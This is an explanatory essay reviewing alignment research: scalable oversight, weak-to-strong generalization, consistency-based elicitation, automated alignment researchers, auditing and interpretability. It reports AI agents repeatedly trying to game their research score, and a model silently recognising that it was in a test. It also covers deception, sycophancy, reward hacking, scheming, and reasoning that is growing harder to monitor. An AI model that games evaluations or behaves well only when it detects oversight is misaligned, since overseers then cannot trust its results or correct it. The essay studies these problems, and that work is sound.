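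*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models make the same mistakes, beyond the overlap expected from their accuracy alone. AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. Student models also gained more from weak-to-strong generalization when their knowledge differed from their supervisors'. Both results favor supervisors that differ from the models they supervise, but the paper also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

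This is a problem for several of Leike's combinations. An assistant closely related to the strong student, as in Sang and colleagues' experiment, may miss the same flaws the student does. If a W2SG reward model used for validation comes from the same pretrained model as the working model, their agreement is weak evidence that an output is good.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

In a November 2024 post, Leike distinguished between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as solving a math problem with a known answer or writing a program that must pass a set of tests, have results that can be checked clearly. Fuzzy tasks depend on judgment, and experts may disagree about them. His July talk gave examples such as judging which of two responses is less offensive and whether an agent harmed anyone during a long series of actions. Alignment research includes many fuzzy tasks.

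Most of the evidence for scalable oversight and W2SG comes from crisp tasks, but developers need these methods mainly for fuzzy ones. On crisp tasks, developers can train a model on the results themselves and don't need a person or reward model to judge its work. Crisp tasks are much more convenient for experiments, because researchers can measure whether a method worked. McAleese and colleagues chose code partly for this reason, and Kirchner and colleagues needed known answers to train both the prover and the verifier.

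Leike proposed some ways around this in the talk. Researchers can plant a flaw in a piece of work and see whether the overseer finds it, even if they don't know how good the original was. They can also train a model to introduce flaws that are serious and hard to spot. In either test, the planted flaws may look quite different from natural ones.

### Consistency in place of human labels

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), by Jiaxin Wen, Leike and others, removed the supervisor's labels altogether. In his 2023 post, Leike had proposed consistency as a check on a model's claims. The paper's method, internal coherence maximization, uses consistency to create training labels.

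The method looks for a set of labels that the model can easily predict from one another and that don't contradict one another. Suppose the task is to mark solutions to math problems as right or wrong. If the labels reflect a concept the model has already learned, such as correctness, seeing some of them helps it predict the rest, while random labels don't help. Marking every solution "right" would also make the labels perfectly predictable, but the ban on contradictions rules this out when two solutions to the same problem give different answers, since they can't both be right.

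A version designed for large datasets works like this:

1. The pretrained model labels every example.
2. The algorithm resolves contradictions by choosing the consistent labels that the model considers most probable.
3. It divides the examples into groups, keeping related ones together.
4. For each group, it trains a copy of the model on all the other groups, has that copy relabel the group, and again resolves any contradictions.
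5. It merges the new labels, trains the model on them, and repeats the process from step 3.

The method matched training on correct labels and beat training on labels from ordinary human raters on three tasks: checking math solutions, judging whether answers about common misconceptions were truthful, and comparing chat responses. It also beat human labels at guessing an author's gender from a blog post, which models do much better than people. The researchers then trained a reward model without human labels and used it to train a Claude assistant with reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant did at least as well as one trained with human labels. This is encouraging for reward modeling, where the 2023 students had recovered only about 10% of the gap, but the two results aren't directly comparable because the models, data and methods differed.

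*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation. Many different rules can fit a small number of labels, so a flexible model may learn the wrong one. Choosing the most coherent behavior favors rules that are simple for the pretrained model, and because that model was trained on a huge amount of text, this simplicity is a good guide to which rules are likely. EleutherAI had interpreted W2SG similarly in 2024, arguing that copying the supervisor's errors fits the weak labels better, but the student starts out more inclined towards the right answers.

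The same explanation implies that the method can only find a rule that already stands out to the model. When the researchers invented an arbitrary preference for poems that mention the sun, the method did no better than chance, because that rule did not stand out to the model. EleutherAI noted a related risk when it repeatedly retrained a strong student on the student's own improved labels. After enough rounds, the student might settle on whatever rule came most naturally to it, even one unrelated to the task. Two rounds brought no consistent improvement.

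As with Leike's consistency checks, a superhuman model's labels could be coherent and still follow informed human opinion, or a deliberate lie, rather than the truth. EleutherAI concluded that developers would still need a more reliable signal than ordinary human judgment to verify how a model had generalized. Scalable oversight is supposed to provide that signal.

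## Automated researchers and the remaining hard tasks, 2026

In January 2026 Leike published *Alignment is not solved*, a post about what Anthropic had and hadn't achieved. His team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025.

He didn't really know why. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks the team had labels for don't benefit from reasoning. Scalable oversight mostly helps a judge by supplying more reasoning, such as a critique or a counterargument. If a rater can tell at a glance which of two replies is ruder, a critique won't change the verdict. If he's right, the methods might still help people judge a research proposal, where reasoning clearly matters. But researchers have few reliable labels for tasks like that, so the guess is hard to test.

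Leike was more optimistic about alignment than he had ever been. Anthropic's best measure of a model's alignment was automated auditing, in which one AI model puts the target model in difficult situations, such as an imminent shutdown, and another judges how the target responds. By this measure, Claude models improved a lot between May and November 2025, and simple additions to the training data were very effective. Leike conceded that these were easy conditions for alignment, because people could still read and understand what the models produced.

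He also thought the automated alignment researcher was in sight. Claude already wrote almost all of the team's research code and read most of the transcripts. Judging alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task, so the failure of 2025 might seem to block the last step. Leike's answer was that researchers can already measure progress in much of the field:

- PGR measures progress in scalable oversight, W2SG and unsupervised elicitation.
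- Automated auditing measures the alignment of models in production.
- Automated attacks measure how well developers can contain a model that may be misaligned.

Elsewhere, he suggested, people could write a scoring guide, let automated researchers optimize for it, and revise it until it was hard to exploit.

### Nine agents on the weak-to-strong problem

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu, Leike and two colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they had set nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to work on weak-to-strong generalization (W2SG). The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The Qwen models had to pick the better of two chat responses, the kind of task on which W2SG had done poorly in 2023.

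Each agent worked in its own sandbox and shared findings and code with the others. It could send predictions to a server, which returned a score for performance gap recovered (PGR). The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data, and otherwise left it alone.

After five days, the agents had reached a PGR of 0.97, using 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 in computing and model costs. Two of the researchers had earlier spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 at best. The comparison favors the agents because, at eight hours a day, the two people put in about 112 hours, a seventh of the agents' total, and they were adjusting known methods rather than looking for new ones. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so 0.97 is the best of many scored attempts. The agents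 repeatedly tried to game the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted, and the researchers disqualified the attempts they found.

The starting points mattered a lot. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, reports that agents without them soon settled on similar ideas and reached a little under three times the human score. Prescribing a sequence of research steps also made the agents perform worse, because it kept them from running a small test of an idea before committing to a full experiment.

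One of the four methods that the researchers tuned by hand, critic training, is close to a direct test of Leike's combinations. It uses reinforcement learning to teach the strong model to write critiques that help the weak teacher judge responses. The best of the four methods scored 0.23, so critic training scored no higher than that. This result is disappointing for combining the two approaches, but it is limited evidence because a model with 0.5 billion parameters may be too weak to use a critique, a problem that Radhakrishnan and colleagues had foreseen.

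### A method built on consistency

Several of the agents' methods used consistency in place of some of the missing supervision. One of them reached a PGR of 0.93. It relies on the fact that a model's preference between two responses shouldn't depend on which one it reads first:

1. Search the strong model's internal activations for a pattern that separates better responses from worse ones in the same way in either order. This step needs no labels. The weak labels only settle which side of the pattern means "better".
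2. Compare the pattern's verdicts with the weak labels, and build a training set in which examples where they agree appear much more often.
3. Fine-tune the strong model once on this set, showing it pairs in both orders.
4. Make small random changes to the model's weights, test them on 200 unlabeled examples, and move the weights in the directions that score best.
5. Do all of this 16 times with different random seeds and combine the resulting models.

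The score in step 4 rewards answers that are both consistent and confident:

score = (1 − |p − (1 − q)|) × |2p − 1|

Here p is the probability the model gives to response A when A comes first, and q is the probability it gives to response B when B comes first. A model that gives A 90% when A comes first and B 10% when B comes first is perfectly consistent and scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. A model that gives 90% to whichever response comes first scores 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. A model that always answers 50% is consistent but scores zero.

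A model that always preferred the longer response could also score 0.8, so consistency alone can't identify quality. The method depends on the weak labels to point the model towards quality, and on this dataset they were good enough to do so.

### Transfer to other tasks and to Claude

The researchers then applied two of the methods that agents had found on the chat data to checking math solutions and computer programs. They could adjust settings but not change the methods. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, which was still about twice the best human-tuned result. The other reached 0.75 on math but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the strong model's own untrained judgments, which were much poorer for code.

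A trial on a production model went less well. Wen and colleagues applied one method to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's training systems and data on which chat responses people find helpful. The method estimates how likely each weak label is to be wrong, given the strong model's preferences, and corrects the labels. The gain was 0.5 points, within the noise. Sonnet 4's base model had shown only faint preferences when it had to give a one-word choice between two responses, so the method had little to correct the labels with. The researchers suspected that they had failed to elicit preferences the model did have, and they hadn't tried letting it reason before choosing.

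Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, while the technical report calls it one of the best. The scores support the technical report, because this method had scored 0.78 on the chat data and the leading method had scored 0.97. The trial therefore doesn't show how the leading method would perform on a production model.

Anthropic chose the problem partly because a solution might help with fuzzy tasks. If agents found W2SG methods that worked across many fields, developers could use those methods to train the agents to judge aspects of research that nobody can score, such as how well Claude plans a project. W2SG would then help produce the automated researcher that improves W2SG, as Leike's plan requires. But nobody could compute a PGR on a fuzzy task to check that the method had carried over. The best method lost half its effect between chat and code, so developers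 would again be taking Leike's leap of faith if they trusted a method to work on fuzzy tasks.

### Ten failures with benchmarks

A follow-up study in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), examined model behavior instead of W2SG. It covered ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user against the facts) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model. Each attempt got about 30 minutes on one chip. The agents couldn't copy the behavior of a stronger model, and the researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities.

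The score was the share of the gap to perfect behavior that a method closed, combined over three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scores zero. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, gave results from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). The top method for every failure also improved behavior on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Training against a single benchmark did not produce gains that carried over. The later title omits "Reliably" and describes the failures as "well-characterized", which fits the result better.

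The study also compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, each of whom had published on one of the failures and had up to eight hours to propose a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers submitted their ideas once and never saw a score, while the agents revised theirs over roughly 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues noted that taking the best of so many noisy results biases the agents' figure upwards, and they didn't treat the contest as a direct comparison.

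The size of the agents' advantage also depends on whether the comparison uses averages or the best methods. On deception, Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap over several runs, while six human proposals averaged 20%. When it compared the best method from each side, the agents' method was only 20% better.

Starting agents from the researchers' ideas brought no improvement. This is only weak evidence that agents don't need human research taste, because every run began with a review of published, human-written literature, and most of the agents' methods stayed close to that literature. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a known technique.

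### A weaker model aligning a stronger one

The last experiment in the August study looks most like Leike's plan. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix all ten failures at once in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

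Sonnet 5 proposed training data for a stronger model, and Petri, an automated audit in which a judge model grades staged conversations, measured whether the stronger model's behavior improved. This is not weak-to-strong generalization, because success didn't depend on Sonnet 5 correctly labeling the stronger model's answers. The result is evidence that a weaker model can do useful research on a stronger one when there is a good separate measure of success.

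The 65% might be lower in practice, because Sonnet 5 optimized for the same audit that produced the final figure and the two models were very close in ability, at 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. Leike's plan had to cover a far wider gap. Across that gap, the judge model might also miss things, which would make its grades weak supervision too.

Chen and colleagues also noted that they didn't test whether the gains last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and that agents can't work on a failure too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They added that some failures may appear only when a model works alone for days. Testing fixes for those would take far longer than 30 minutes, so alignment research might speed up less than capabilities research.

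### Research that nobody can grade

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the part of the work that has no score. The researchers, from the UK's AI Security Institute, published it in May, between the two Anthropic studies. They argue that automated research could convince developers that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents aren't scheming.

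Their argument is about the final product of alignment research, an estimate of how likely the next model is to be scheming. Developers can't measure this directly, because they can't safely give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe and see what it does. They have to infer it from substitutes such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models. How much evidence each substitute provides about scheming is a fuzzy judgment, and people may be systematically wrong about it.

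Errors can enter when reviewers miss a mistake in an individual study, or when developers badly combine studies that are each sound within their stated uncertainty. Suppose ten papers each indicate that a model is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how language models behave. Developers who treat them as independent evidence will be far too confident, because one mistake in the theory would undermine all ten. The same weakness applies to Leike's consistency checks.

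Human research has these problems too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect them to be worse with agents. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing to the model under test that it is being tested. Copies of one model share their training and therefore many of their errors. They can also produce more papers than anyone has time to read carefully. In most sciences later work exposes such mistakes, but in alignment, developers might release a misaligned model before that happens.

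The agents would therefore have to make these judgments well the first time. Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train them to do this, roughly matching the two halves of Leike's plan.

One approach is to train on an easier task and rely on generalization. For example, developers who want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest might instead train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests. If those tests don't measure honesty well, the agent learns to predict a bad measure. Nobody can check how well the skill carried over without being able to judge the harder task, which was the original difficulty. This approach is broader than weak-to-strong generalization, since the labels on the easier task may be good, but it also requires trusting that the model will generalize as intended.

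The other approach, scalable oversight, would break the judgment into parts that people can check. Some parts will still be fuzzy. For example, a person may have to decide how far results from a small, artificially misaligned model apply to a large one, and experts may disagree. Breaking up the judgment still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows whether that is true for alignment research. The parts are also hard to recombine. Debate was designed for arguments in which a conclusion follows from its steps, whereas a safety estimate combines many probabilities that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues know of no existing method that handles this well.

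They see a use for combining generalization with scalable oversight. Training on an easier task may be more efficient, and scalable oversight could then verify that the skill has generalized. Leike proposed a similar division of labor in 2023.

### The reply in Leike's post

Leike's January post predates the paper but contains much of a reply to it. He wrote that developers don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. People can understand the work of a human-level researcher in their own field, so at this stage they aren't supervising work beyond their understanding.

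He also listed ways around poor research taste. Developers could train models on examples of good taste, or let them try many ideas, including unpromising ones, and filter the findings afterwards. They could also have models replicate the most interesting results many times. If none of this worked, automating the engineering would still make human researchers much more productive, since decisions that depend on taste took up only a small part of their time.

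This is a good reply about finding methods, and the experiments of April and August support it. It is less convincing about judging whether a model is safe. Replication removes errors that vary between attempts, but ten copies of a model may all make the same misjudgment. A reader made a similar objection under the post, adding that all research involves small judgments, even about what an agent chooses to plot, so people can't check them separately. The share of time that taste takes up is also a poor measure of its importance, since a decision to release a model might take one meeting.

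It is harder to settle whether experts can reliably follow the work of a human-level researcher. Experts have an advantage in their own field, but they could still be misled by work they can read, as the evaluators in the 2024 RLHF experiment were. Much depends on how long reviewers have for each result, and agents that cost a few dollars an hour will produce many results.

### Looking inside the model

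Of the checks in Leike's 2023 post, interpretability depends least on what a model writes. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain fully how neural networks work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote that over the past year the team had moved towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

One reason is that written reasoning is becoming a poorer guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey concluded that monitoring models' internal activity had become more urgent.

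*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026) described one tool for this. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns a piece of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a short text. The second tries to reconstruct the numbers from the text alone, and reinforcement learning trains both copies to make the reconstruction as close as possible. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the texts revealed cases in which the model had registered that it was in a test without mentioning it. Auditors who read only the model's output would miss this, which matters because a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test.

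The training rewards texts that allow a good reconstruction but doesn't directly require them to be true. The texts became more informative during training, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still used independent methods to confirm their audit findings.
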